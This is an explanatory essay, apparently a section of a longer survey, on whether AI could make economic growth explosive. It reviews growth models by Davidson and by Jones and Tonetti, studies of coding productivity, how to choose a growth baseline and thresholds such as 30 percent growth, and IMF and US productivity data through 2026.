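*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021), a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, traces ten thousand years of accelerating growth to a feedback loop in which more ideas raised output, higher output supported more people, and more people had more ideas. The loop broke around 1880 in the richest countries, where people began having fewer children as they grew richer. Capital and technology still grew with output, but the number of workers no longer did, and growth in output per person settled at about 2 percent a year. AI that could replace human labor would restore the loop, because a larger economy can build more AI.

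Such AI would also avoid the diminishing returns to capital. If it can do everything workers do, an economy can double its machines and its workers together, which doubles output. Growth can then continue even if technology doesn't improve.

How fast it continues depends on what an AI worker costs. Suppose that capital's exponent is one third, capital is initially worth three years of output, people invest 24 percent of output, 5 percent of everything wears out each year, and an AI worker is as productive as the average person. With a fixed human workforce and no new technology, growth would fade to zero. With AI workers, it would approach these rates once they far outnumbered people:

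| Cost of an AI worker, in years of an average worker's output | Long-run growth |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5% |
| 1 | 3.8% |
| 0.5 | 9% |
| 0.25 | 17% |

The table leaves out the cost of electricity and assumes that AI workers last as long as other capital, though computer chips generally don't. If AI workers lost 20 percent of their value each year, growth would be about 8 percent in the last row and roughly zero in the row above it. Fast growth therefore requires AI that is cheap and reasonably durable as well as able to do any job, and for physical work the price includes a robot.

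Research strengthens the loop, because an idea that halves the cost of an AI worker moves the economy down a row in the table, and the additional output can pay for more research. The growth rate would then keep rising instead of settling at a high level.

Davidson concludes that growth above 30 percent a year by 2100 is plausible but far from certain, and that stagnation is plausible too, since slowing population growth means fewer new researchers. One objection is that growth has never been close to 30 percent a year. In the survey of long-run growth forecasts that Davidson consulted, every expert gave about a 90 percent chance that average growth per person would stay below 5 percent. But nobody had asked them about AI, and they rated their own expertise at about 6 out of 10.

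Another objection is that such models predict infinite output within a finite time, which is impossible. Land, energy or something else would have to stop the process, but this doesn't establish how fast growth could get first. A stronger objection is that De Long inferred premodern incomes from population growth, so his series can't independently confirm that population and output drove each other. But the arithmetic of workers that can be accumulated like capital doesn't depend on that history. It depends on whether AI can replace human workers, including in the last few tasks that would otherwise limit output.

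### Computing hardware as capital

So far, AI's clearest effect on American growth may come from the spending on it. *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence's Impact on Productivity Growth* (Sytsma 2025), a RAND paper, compares the 2010s with the period since 2023. The contribution of capital deepening to productivity growth rose from about 0.3 to 0.9 percentage points a year, and that of improvements in workforce skills rose from 0.2 to 0.4 points. TFP growth improved modestly.

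Sytsma doesn't attribute the change to AI, and even the part that comes from data centers is hard to interpret because growth accounting values new capital at an average return. If a data center turns out to be nearly useless, growth accounting still attributes some growth to capital and records the shortfall in output as lower TFP.

Adding hardware brings diminishing returns unless the hardware replaces workers. Diminishing returns have already been strong in computing, which became cheaper faster than people found uses for it. A chip now holds 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. Yet the share of American private business income that goes to owners of information technology rose only from 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0 percent.

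New equipment can also take decades to raise productivity. American factories could buy electric motors in the 1880s and 1890s, but productivity growth didn't pick up until the 1920s. At first, owners just replaced the steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came when they rearranged the factory so that each machine had its own motor. Firms adopting AI likewise have to retrain staff and redesign their work. Accountants treat much of that investment as an ordinary cost, so measured productivity can dip before it rises. Sytsma also points to electricity as a constraint. The International Energy Agency expects data centers' electricity demand to more than double by 2030, and power grids expand slowly.

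### Catching up with better advice

Sytsma describes a study of a customer service company that gave its staff an AI assistant. The number of problems they solved per hour rose by 14 percent on average and by 34 percent among novices and less skilled workers, while the most experienced hardly improved. In effect, the assistant passed on the best workers' methods to everyone else, which is catch-up within one company.

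Extending this to whole countries is a guess. The case for it is that about two thirds of the gap in income per person between countries reflects productivity, and much of productivity is know-how. A good AI adviser on crop diseases or factory maintenance could be worth a lot where there are few human experts. But farms and factories also need equipment and reliable electricity, which advice doesn't provide. Comin and Mestieri found that poor countries fell behind mainly in how widely they used new technologies, even as those technologies reached them sooner than before.

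Catch-up can also add only a limited amount of growth. A country with a quarter of the frontier's income that closed the gap in 50 years would grow 2.8 percentage points a year faster than the frontier during that time, and then the extra growth would end. AI could even hinder catch-up if it replaced the low-wage factory and office work with which countries have often begun to catch up.

### Weak links

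Charles Jones, whose growth accounting attributes half of American growth to research, has developed the main argument that AI will speed up growth only slowly. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti 2026) treats production as a collection of tasks, each done by people or machines. Some tasks are weak links, which limit total output no matter how well the economy performs the others.

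The strength of the constraint depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. At zero, output is no larger than the scarcest task allows. If machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of GDP, and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of

(1 / (1 – s))^(σ/(1 – σ))

Software is about 2 percent of GDP. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 0.5, infinitely productive software would raise output by about 2 percent. Jones and Tonetti also consider infinitely productive machines for all cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP. Output would then rise by less than a fifth if σ is 0.3, the value they prefer. It would rise by half if σ is 0.5 and more than triple if σ is 0.75.

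"Nothing else changes" is a strong condition because it leaves the former office workers idle. If they moved to physical work and did it as well as the people already there, the gain at σ = 0.3 would be nearly 50 percent.

#### How much automation contributed in the past

Jones and Tonetti apply the same model to American history. A firm automates a task when a machine becomes as cheap as a worker, so the switch itself saves almost nothing. The gain comes later, because the machine keeps improving faster than the worker would have. TFP growth is then

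baseline growth + capital's share × (machine improvement – human improvement)

One estimate for American private business between 1950 and 2023 puts baseline growth at no more than –0.1 percent a year and the gap between machines and people at 3.6 percentage points or more. With a capital share of 0.35, this gives total factor productivity growth of 1.2 percent a year.

They then ask what would have happened if firms had never automated any task that people still did in 1950. Machines would have kept improving, but only at the tasks they already did, which would have become so cheap that capital's share of income fell almost to zero. TFP growth would have lost 1.0 of its 1.2 points, or 87 percent.

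That percentage is very uncertain. It falls to 57 percent if σ is 0.1 and rises to 134 percent, more than all the growth that occurred, if σ is 0.5. Jones and Tonetti dated the automation of tasks by asking ChatGPT to list essential tasks and judge how far each was automated in each decade. If the true pace of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the minimum gap between machines and people shrinks from 3.6 points to 0.1, and the model no longer shows that freezing automation would have reduced growth much.

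The 87 percent can overlap with estimates of research's share, because researchers designed many of the machines and the same growth can depend on both research and automation. The calculation also assumes that machines would have improved just as fast without new tasks to take over, although firms would have had less reason to improve them.

#### Projections with AI

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add a feedback loop in which automation produces ideas and ideas make more automation possible. In their first scenario, where AI continues the historical pattern, growth in US income per person rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and income in 2060 is 13 percent above its old trend.

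In their second scenario, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and nears 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite around 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. In his slides for *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), from a talk about a month later, Jones raises this scenario's growth rate for 2040 from about 10 percent to 13 percent.

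The first scenario is less tame than it appears. Its long-run growth rate is

g = Φn / (1 – Φ)

where n is population growth and Φ measures how strongly growth feeds on itself. Jones and Tonetti's estimate of Φ is 0.95, which with population growth of 1 percent implies eventual growth of 19 percent a year. If Φ were 0.75, it would be 3 percent. Above 1, growth explodes. An estimate derived from ChatGPT's automation dates can't tell these futures apart, so the scenario is more useful for the next few decades than for the distant future.

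Forecasts for the next decade also vary widely. Jones and Tonetti cite two. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points to annual TFP growth. In a reply, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel change some of his assumptions and get 0.7 points.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blog post written after one of Jones's talks, predicts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. It forecasts that robots will be about as capable as people at general physical work by around 2030. Human labor would then no longer be a weak link, and the value of σ would matter little. Other factors, such as energy, would still limit growth.

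Jones and Tonetti's model gives the same result once machines can do every task, so the disagreement is about when that happens. Jones and Tonetti extrapolate from decades in which each machine did a narrow job. Bayesian Investor extrapolates from the growing length of the tasks that AI can complete, which is mostly evidence about cognitive work, and assumes that physical work will follow. Both methods rely on weak evidence, because general-purpose machines differ from the narrow ones of the past, and physical jobs such as rewiring an old house differ from tasks done on a computer.

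Growth could explode before every task is automated, even with bottlenecks. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Davidson and colleagues in which this happens if automation spreads fast enough.

### AI as researchers

Benjamin Jones applies the same idea to laboratories in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). The bottleneck strength he prefers corresponds to a σ of 0.5.

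A project might need eight months of experiments followed by four months of analysis. If AI makes the analysis instant, the project takes eight months instead of twelve, so it goes 1.5 times as fast. If the analysis also took up a third of the budget, the laboratory can use the savings to hire 50% more experimenters. Together, these changes make progress 2.25 times as fast, and further improvements in the analysis can't make it any faster.

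American laboratories spend about a third of their budgets on things other than researchers. Starting from there, the model gives these upper limits:

| What AI can do infinitely well | Maximum speed-up |
|---|---|
| Half of the work machines do now | 1.44 times |
| All the work machines do now | 2.25 times |
| That, plus 25% of researchers' tasks | 4 times |
| That, plus 50% of researchers' tasks | 9 times |
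| That, plus 90% of researchers' tasks | 225 times |

The range of tasks AI can do matters much more than how well it does them. Pure mathematics and software design consist almost entirely of thinking, so AI could speed them up greatly, but drug development and particle physics need experiments, which take time even if they are designed very well.

The evidence for bottlenecks this strong is decent but indirect. Benjamin Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor estimated them for hundreds of scientific and technical fields, and the median was close to the value Jones uses. But they studied how the abilities of human team members combine, which may not be how people and AI combine. Jones also points out that his computer takes a minute to do a matrix calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics hasn't advanced at anything like that rate.

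Two further effects would weaken the link to world growth. The economy combines the results of many fields, so slow progress in housing or health care holds down the average even if software improves quickly. Ideas also get harder to find. The parameter β measures how quickly this happens, and its economy-wide value is 3. At that value, a permanent fourfold increase in research effort would at first quadruple the growth rate of ideas, but the effect would fade, leaving the stock of ideas 59 percent larger than it would otherwise have been. Keeping idea growth at 4 percent a year would require effective research effort to grow 12 percent a year. Human researchers have never managed that for long, but AI might if the computing power available for research keeps growing quickly.

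### Ordinary work or research first

Erdil and Barnett expect most of AI's economic value to come from ordinary work. They point out in an Epoch AI article that a 1 percent increase in labor raises American output by about 0.6 percent, roughly five times as much as a 1 percent increase in research does. The country also spends about 20 times as much on labor in general as on research labor. A company renting out AI workers will find most of its customers outside research, especially since most of the benefits of research go to people who didn't pay for it.

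They also think AI will take over many ordinary jobs before it can take over research. They classify only 6 of the 14 tasks in an official description of medical scientists' work as ones for which pure reasoning is enough, and only one of the five most important. The other tasks include handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples and directing studies.

Critics reply that the past share of research was small partly because good researchers were scarce and expensive, which AI would change. They expect AI companies to automate their own research early, because researchers are highly paid, the work tolerates failed attempts and few regulations restrict it. Science may also depend less on weak links than a factory does, since one excellent idea can make up for many bad ones.

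Erdil and Barnett's own figures support the critics on one point. If research has a fifth of labor's effect but a twentieth of its cost, an additional AI worker initially raises output about four times as much in research as in ordinary work. The ratio is under three if one counts only the researchers' contribution and not their equipment's. So research can account for a small part of past growth and still be the best place for the next worker.

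The advantage of putting AI workers in research shrinks as research expands. With these numbers, the next AI worker would be equally useful in research or elsewhere once research labor had grown fourfold. If research's effect is half of labor's, as Erdil and Barnett calculate from estimates by Charles Jones and his co-authors, research labor would have to grow tenfold. In both cases, research would still employ fewer workers than the rest of the economy. So to maximize output, a society would send its first AI workers to research and most of the later ones elsewhere. Private companies would probably send fewer to research, because they can't charge for the benefits that reach everyone else.

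The calculation leaves out the critics' strongest argument, that AI could speed up its own research. If better algorithms let the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, and those researchers double efficiency again in less time, progress accelerates without new hardware. Erdil and Barnett consider this about as likely as not if research requires only thinking. But AI researchers also need computing power for experiments, which has grown three- to fourfold a year, about as fast as algorithms have improved. They calculate that if the elasticity of substitution between thinking and experiments is 0.7, as it is between labor and capital in American manufacturing, the acceleration would end before algorithms became ten times as efficient.

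Erdil and Barnett admit that nobody has a good estimate of that elasticity for AI research. Critics add that AI could improve chip designs, which would ease the shortage of computing power. Past growth provides very little evidence about this part of the dispute, because no earlier research produced more researchers. Erdil and Barnett still think that automating research would add at least a few percentage points to annual growth, even if AI did nothing else.

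### Faster coding and finished software

Software is the best place to check whether doing tasks faster leads to more output, because AI took over much of the coding early and developers leave detailed records. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who began using AI with similar developers who had not, and counted commits, the changes that developers save to a project. Autocomplete raised commits by 40 percent. Adding coding agents that work in conversation with the developer brought the increase to 140 percent, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180 percent.

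MIT Sloan reports that finished software releases rose by only about 30 percent. Quartz (2026) reports that conversational tools increased lines of code written by 741 percent but releases by only 20 percent. People still had to decide what to build, review the code and approve it. Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps in four large app stores but no increase in total usage.

The usage figure is hard to interpret because people have limited time for apps, so a better app can replace a worse one without increasing total usage. The other findings fit the weak-link account well. Demirer and colleagues estimate the elasticity between AI and human effort at 0.25, close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti took mostly from studies of labor and capital.

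At an elasticity of 0.25, if a 180 percent increase in coding raises releases by 30 percent while people do the same amount of everything else, even infinite coding would raise them by only about 33 percent. Larger gains would have to come from the other stages, either because AI takes over reviewing and testing or because programmers who no longer write code do more of that work themselves. The study covers the first few years of these tools, when most firms still used procedures designed for human programmers, much as the first electrified factories kept layouts designed for steam power.

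## Choosing a baseline and testing for acceleration

If AI makes growth "ten times faster", growth could be 59 percent a year or 10 percent, depending on the starting rate. Five starting rates could reasonably be considered normal.

| Baseline | Doubling time | Ten times faster: doubling time | Growth a year | Output after ten such years | Suits claims about |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson's industrial mode, 4.7% | 15 years | 1.5 years | 59% | ×100 | Comparisons with farming and hunting |
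| World output since 1950, 3.7% | 19 years | 1.9 years | 44% | ×38 | Breaks with postwar experience |
| World output forecast for 2030, 2.8% | 25 years | 2.5 years | 32% | ×16 | What AI adds to world output |
| Frontier output per person, 2% | 35 years | 3.5 years | 22% | ×7 | Living standards in rich countries |
| Frontier growth from new ideas, 1% | 70 years | 7 years | 10% | ×2.7 | Faster research |

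The table multiplies each continuous growth rate by ten, which divides the doubling time by ten. Ten years at the new rate produce as much growth as a century at the old one, so the fifth column also quantifies "a century of progress in a decade".

Hanson's fifteen-year doubling time is the right figure for comparing industry with farming, because the doubling times for both come from the same long series. It is a poor baseline for current statistics, which make no allowance for new goods. World economic growth since 2000 has been more than a quarter below the rate that a fifteen-year doubling implies, so AI would have to make up that shortfall before its effect counted as an acceleration.

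People also measure a claim about one row against the baseline in another. Suppose AI makes new ideas arrive ten times as fast, and everyone in the world can use them at once. Their contribution to growth rises from 1 percentage point a year to 10. World growth then rises from 2.8% a year to 11.8%, so the world economy grows about four times as fast, not ten, and output doubles about every six years.

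### Hanson's forecast of a week to a month

Hanson's best-known forecast depends heavily on the choice of baseline. He wrote in IEEE Spectrum in 2008 that growth became about 250 times as fast when farming replaced hunting, and about 60 times as fast when industry replaced farming. If the next transition followed the same pattern, he argued, an economy that doubled about every fifteen years would speed up until it doubled in "somewhere from a week to a month".

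Those numbers are inconsistent. Fifteen years is 5,479 days. Dividing by 250 gives 22 days and by 60 gives 91, so the range should be three weeks to three months. Starting from 6.3 years, the industrial doubling time in Hanson's preferred fit, gives 9 to 38 days, or roughly a week to a month. The economist Arnold Kling quoted the same passage in a blog post that June (Kling (2008)), so the mismatch was there from the start.

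The 60 depends on the baseline too, since it is farming's 900 years divided by 15. If T is today's doubling time in years, a repeat of the last speed-up would give

next doubling time = T / (900 / T) = T² / 900

so an error in T counts twice.

| Doubling time today | 250 times faster | 60 times faster | Repeat of the last speed-up, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.3 years | 9 days | 38 days | 16 days |
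| 15 years | 22 days | 3 months | 3 months |
| 20 years | 29 days | 4 months | 5 months |
| 25 years | 37 days | 5 months | 8 months |

An economy that doubles every month grows about 4,000-fold in a year, while one that doubles every eight months grows nearly threefold. Both rates would be unprecedented, but people could plausibly still make decisions while the economy grew at the slower rate.

The 1998 paper has an even wider range. From the blended fit, Hanson projected a next doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks, which he called "a remarkably precise estimate". The plain sum of exponentials, which produces the fifteen-year figure, gave 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years, depending on which past speed-up he repeated. The longer times come from the 58-year term, which matches no known era. Growth after 2000 fits the plain sum better, so the forecast of weeks relies on the weaker version of the model.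 Both versions extrapolate from a handful of transitions.

### For and against using a forecast

Whether AI has sped up the economy depends on how fast it would have grown without AI. The past average is a good baseline only if nothing else that affects growth is changing, but other things are. In April 2024, Li and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) projected that world growth would fall to 2.8 percent by 2030 without policy action or a boost from new technology.

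| Points of world growth a year | 2000–2019 | 2030, projected |
|---|---|---|
| Labor | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Capital | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| TFP | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Total | 3.8 | 2.8 |

(Small discrepancies come from rounding.)

More than half of the decline comes from labor. Li and colleagues expect the world's labor supply to grow only 0.3 percent in 2030, and to shrink by 0.6 percent in China and 0.5 percent in the European Union. If the world economy grew 3.8 percent that year, it would match the 2000–2019 average, and someone using that average as the baseline would conclude that AI had no effect. But that growth would be a full percentage point above the forecast, or more than a third higher than expected.

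Something other than AI could still have caused that extra point. Li and colleagues estimate that ambitious but not unprecedented market reforms would add 1.2 points to world growth, more than the 0.1 to 0.8 points they estimate for AI. A breakup of world trade into rival blocs could subtract as much as 0.8 points. The gap between actual growth and a forecast baseline therefore reflects the combined effect of every surprise, and isolating AI's effect requires further evidence.

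A historical average has an advantage over a forecast as a baseline, because nobody can adjust it to suit an argument. Forecasters also have a mixed record. Between April 2008 and April 2024, the IMF lowered its five-year-ahead forecast of world growth by 1.8 percentage points. Li and colleagues found no bias toward pessimism and suspect that part of the decline corrected earlier optimism. If the forecasts are still too optimistic, growth without AI would be lower than 2.8 percent, and an AI contribution could go unnoticed.

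The labor figure in the forecast is fairly reliable because nearly everyone who will be working in 2030 has already been born, though migration and the share of people who choose to work could still change it. The capital figure is less reliable, since it depended on the assumption that private investment would stay weak, partly because firms expected slow growth. Accepting only the fall in labor's contribution gives a baseline of 3.2 percent and a doubling time of 22 years.

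A cruder method gives a similar answer. Output per person has grown about 2.05 percent a year since 1950, and population now grows about 0.9 percent a year, for a total of 2.95 percent. Under the United Nations' projections, population growth averages only about 0.4 percent a year until population peaks in the 2080s, which would lower the total to 2.45 percent and lengthen the doubling time to 28 years. The no-AI baseline therefore falls over time, and steady world economic growth over the next few decades would be evidence that something had offset the decline in population growth.

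A forecast is the better baseline for judging AI's effect, provided it was made before the results were known and its components are shown. A range of 2.8 to 3.2 percent for 2030 is about as precise as the evidence allows. Calling the forecast "no AI" is slightly inaccurate, because the productivity trend behind it includes years when firms already used machine learning to rank search results and detect fraud.

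### What the newest forecasts already include

The latest forecasts already include the AI boom, so they are less suitable as a baseline than recent forecasts normally would be. In January 2026 the IMF forecast growth of 3.3 percent for the year and listed AI investment among the forces supporting it (*World Economic Outlook Update* (2026)). It cut the figure to 3.1 percent in April, after war broke out in the Middle East, and to 3.0 percent in July. The July edition of *World Economic Outlook Update* (2026) attributes the modest slowdown to the war, partly offset by AI-related demand. By October the forecast was back at 3.1 percent, because gains in economies that benefited from AI investment had offset losses in those hurt by the war, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

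In its October forecast, the IMF expects global growth to slow from 3.5 percent in 2025 to 3.1 percent in 2026 and recover to 3.4 percent in 2027, as Hou (2026) reports in Yicai's *IMF：全球经济增速较去年下调至3.1%，通胀风险重燃*. The IMF treats AI as a source of demand for chips, servers and buildings, but considers it still an open question whether AI will also raise supply by making workers more productive.

Expectations about productivity still affect the forecast, since firms build data centers because they expect them to be profitable. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook, April 2026* (2026) lists a reassessment of those expectations among the main risks to growth. Faster adoption could instead add up to 0.3 percentage points to growth in 2026, according to an IMF estimate reported by The Truth International.

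Using these forecasts as a no-AI baseline would hide part of AI's effect on growth. If AI investment adds 0.3 percentage points to growth and the forecast already includes them, growth that matches the forecast will show no acceleration. The April 2024 projection avoids this by putting AI in a separate scenario, though it also predates the war. The World Bank's headline forecasts aren't comparable with the IMF's because they weight countries using market exchange rates instead of purchasing power parities.

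### Thresholds for dramatic growth

Two thresholds come up often in discussions of transformative AI. In his report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson asks about growth of 30 percent a year, a doubling time of 2.6 years. Paul Christiano's test, from his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, is whether world output will double over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year.

| Threshold | Growth a year | Doubling time | Multiple of the 15-year pace | Multiple of the 25-year pace |
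|---|---|---|---|---|
| One point above the 2030 forecast | 3.8% | 19 years | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Double-digit growth | 10% | 7.3 years | 2.1 | 3.4 |
| Four-year doubling | 19% | 4 years | 3.8 | 6.3 |
| 30 percent growth | 30% | 2.6 years | 5.7 | 9.5 |
| One-year doubling | 100% | 1 year | 15 | 25 |

Thirty percent growth is close to "ten times faster" than the forecast baseline but less than six times faster than Hanson's. The thresholds are absolute, so people who disagree about the baseline can still agree on whether the economy has crossed one.

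Christiano's test measures how abrupt an acceleration is. The four-year doubling has to end before the one-year doubling begins, because otherwise the one-year doubling would satisfy both conditions by itself. Hanson's scenario would probably fail this test, because he expected the economy to double annually within three years of a noticeable departure from normal fluctuations. If growth starts at 4.6 percent and rises by a constant factor each year until output doubles in the third year after the last normal one, output grows only about 63 percent in the four years before that doubling.

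None of these thresholds is useful for early detection. In Hanson's illustration of a transition in the 2040s, the first visible effect is a 6 percent rise in the growth rate, which is less than 0.2 of a percentage point for an economy growing 3 percent a year. The IMF has revised its estimate of world growth by that much after the year had ended, from 3.3 percent for 2025 in January 2026 to 3.5 percent by October.

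### How to read new data

Smaller accelerations call for more care with the statistics. A workable procedure has six steps.

1. Fix the baseline and the data series before the new figures come out. The IMF's average for 2000–2019 is 3.8 percent, while World Bank data give 3.5 percent for the same years. Comparing an IMF figure with a World Bank average would produce an acceleration of 0.3 points out of nothing.
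2. Remove the business cycle, either by averaging over a whole cycle or by adjusting for utilization, meaning how hard people work and how many hours machines run. A factory that adds a night shift to meet a rush of orders produces more from the same machines without any new technology.
3. Separate the AI investment boom from what AI produces. If spending on data centers rises from 1 to 1.5 percent of output in a year and displaces nothing else, it adds half a point to growth that year. Once spending levels off, even at the higher share, it adds nothing further, and any lasting gain has to come from the work the data centers do. In national figures, imported chips don't count as domestic output, so a country that buys its chips abroad gets a smaller boost.
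4. Check hours, capital and TFP separately. Extra output from extra hours of human work is usually not AI's doing, and extra output from equipment lasts only as long as capital per worker keeps rising.
5. Allow for lags, since firms often spend years reorganizing before a technology pays.
6. Allow for benefits that GDP misses, and make the same allowance in the baseline. Only growth in the missing share affects the growth rate. If uncounted benefits from free AI services rose from 1 to 2 percent of output over five years, true growth would be about 0.2 points a year higher than measured growth. Li and colleagues call the importance of such errors an open question, citing one study that found little support for them as an explanation of the productivity slowdown and another that attributed a significant share of it to them.

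The third step is easy to overdo. AI is the reason for the boom, so excluding all of the investment understates AI's effect on current growth, but including all of it makes a construction boom look like a permanent change in the growth rate. It is better to report growth both with and without the investment.

Noise sets a limit on what any procedure can detect. If growth varies around its average with a standard deviation of s, then picking out a change of size d with reasonable confidence takes about

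n = (2s / d)²

observations. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics figures for early 2023 to early 2026, quarterly growth in American output per hour ranged from –0.9 to 5.2 percent at annual rates, with a standard deviation of about 2 points. Detecting a half-point acceleration would take 64 quarters, or 16 years, and a one-point acceleration would take four years. An acceleration of five points would show up almost at once. The formula treats quarters as independent and the old growth rate as known, so these times are only rough.

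### World growth in 2026

World growth averages 3.3 percent a year over 2025–2027 in the IMF's figures, if its forecasts for the last two years hold. That is half a percentage point below the 2000–2019 average and 0.1 to 0.5 points above the no-AI baseline for 2030. The comparison with 2030 slightly overstates AI's contribution, because labor supply is growing faster now than it will be then.

Some of the excess is plainly due to the investment boom, which also raises growth in other countries. Hou reports a 2026 growth forecast of 3.3 percent for South Korea, thanks to foreign demand for semiconductors, compared with 0.7 percent for Japan. The war lowers growth, and nobody can separate the two effects precisely. If AI has raised world growth so far, the effect is too small to distinguish from the effects of the war, the boom and ordinary forecast errors. The world economy is certainly not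 growing faster than its recent historical pace.

Early acceleration is also hard to detect in world totals. The United States produces roughly 15 percent of world output at purchasing power parities, so an extra percentage point of American growth adds only about 0.15 points to world growth. An early effect should appear first in American productivity.

### American productivity in 2026

American output per hour grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Over the year to that quarter it grew 2.1 percent, as output rose 2.3 percent and hours rose 0.2 percent. These figures are preliminary. The Bureau raised its estimate for the second quarter from 1.4 to 2.1 percent and will publish a revised third-quarter figure on December 8.

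Longer averages are more informative:

| Measure, growth a year | Earlier period | Recent period |
|---|---|---|
| Output per hour, Bureau of Labor Statistics | 1.5% (2007–19) | 2.2% (2019 to third quarter of 2026) |
| TFP, Bureau of Labor Statistics | 0.6% (2007–19) | 1.0% (2019–25) |
| Output per hour, San Francisco Fed | 1.5% (2005–22) | 2.5% (2023 to mid-2026) |
| TFP adjusted for utilization, San Francisco Fed | 0.5% (2005–22) | 0.7% (2023 to mid-2026) |

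Growth in output per hour has clearly picked up, but whether this counts as an acceleration depends on the baseline. The rate since 2019 is 2.2 percent, which is 0.7 points above that of the previous business cycle but equal to the average since 1947. The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* makes a stronger case for a revival, putting the current trend at 2.5 percent and comparing it with the boom of 1997–2005. It also raises the possibility that immigration has distorted the figures. If surveys missed some of the hours that recent immigrants worked, output per hour would look higher than it was.

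Most of the improvement disappears at the second and fourth steps. Li (2026), in *SF FedViews*, found that more capital per hour and more intensive use of existing resources supplied 1.3 of the 2.5 points since 2023, almost double their earlier contribution. TFP adjusted for utilization contributed 0.7 points, only 0.2 more than in 2005–22 and far below the 2 percent of 1996–2004. In the San Francisco Fed's quarterly series, unadjusted TFP grew 1.1 percent over the four quarters to mid-2026, but adjusted TFP fell 0.4 percent. Estimates of utilization over a few quarters are rough, so the decline is weak evidence that technology has regressed, but it does not support the idea of a surge.

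Annual TFP growth also varies too much for one good year to show acceleration. American TFP grew 3.9 percent in 2021, fell 1.1 percent in 2022 and grew 1.6 percent in 2023, according to FRED's copy of the official series. In *Total factor productivity, 2025* (2026), the Bureau reports that it grew 1.5 percent in 2024 and 0.8 percent in 2025. Despite the headlines about data centers, the Bureau's figure for growth in capital input in 2025 was 2.7 percent, in line with the previous four years. Capital per hour rose partly because hours hardly grew.

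If AI caused the improvement, it should be concentrated in the industries that use AI most. Li checked four of these industries and found that professional services contributed more to productivity growth in 2024–25 than before the pandemic, but information, finance and education didn't. This is only moderate evidence against AI having had a large effect so far, because output in finance and education is hard to measure.

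Workers' share of output is a more ambiguous sign. It was 53.0 percent in the third quarter, the lowest since records began in 1947. Machines that replace workers would lower it, but so would higher profit margins or wages that lag behind prices.

The best reason to keep an open mind about acceleration is that it can take time to show up clearly in the data. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) uses a statistical model in which the American economy switches between periods of high and low productivity growth. At the end of 2025, the model gave a 57 percent probability of being in a high-growth period based on output per hour, and 21 percent based on TFP. The model gives similarly mixed results using data that stop in 1997, even though a boom was already under way. Output per hour had begun to pull ahead of TFP in mid-1996, as it has recently.

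One precedent doesn't establish a pattern, and a wave of investment that never paid off would look the same at this stage. The model is also designed to detect a return to growth like that of the 1990s. It has no category for growth faster than the United States has ever had, so even a probability near 100 percent would not help predict whether growth will reach the thresholds of 19 or 30 percent.

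Adjusted TFP growth near 2 percent for three or four years would be persuasive evidence of an AI acceleration if the growth was largest in industries that use AI heavily and continued after investment in data centers leveled off. The equivalent for the world would be growth of 4 percent or more on the IMF's measure while the workforce barely grows. Growth of 4 percent would still be slower than Hanson's pace of doubling every fifteen years.
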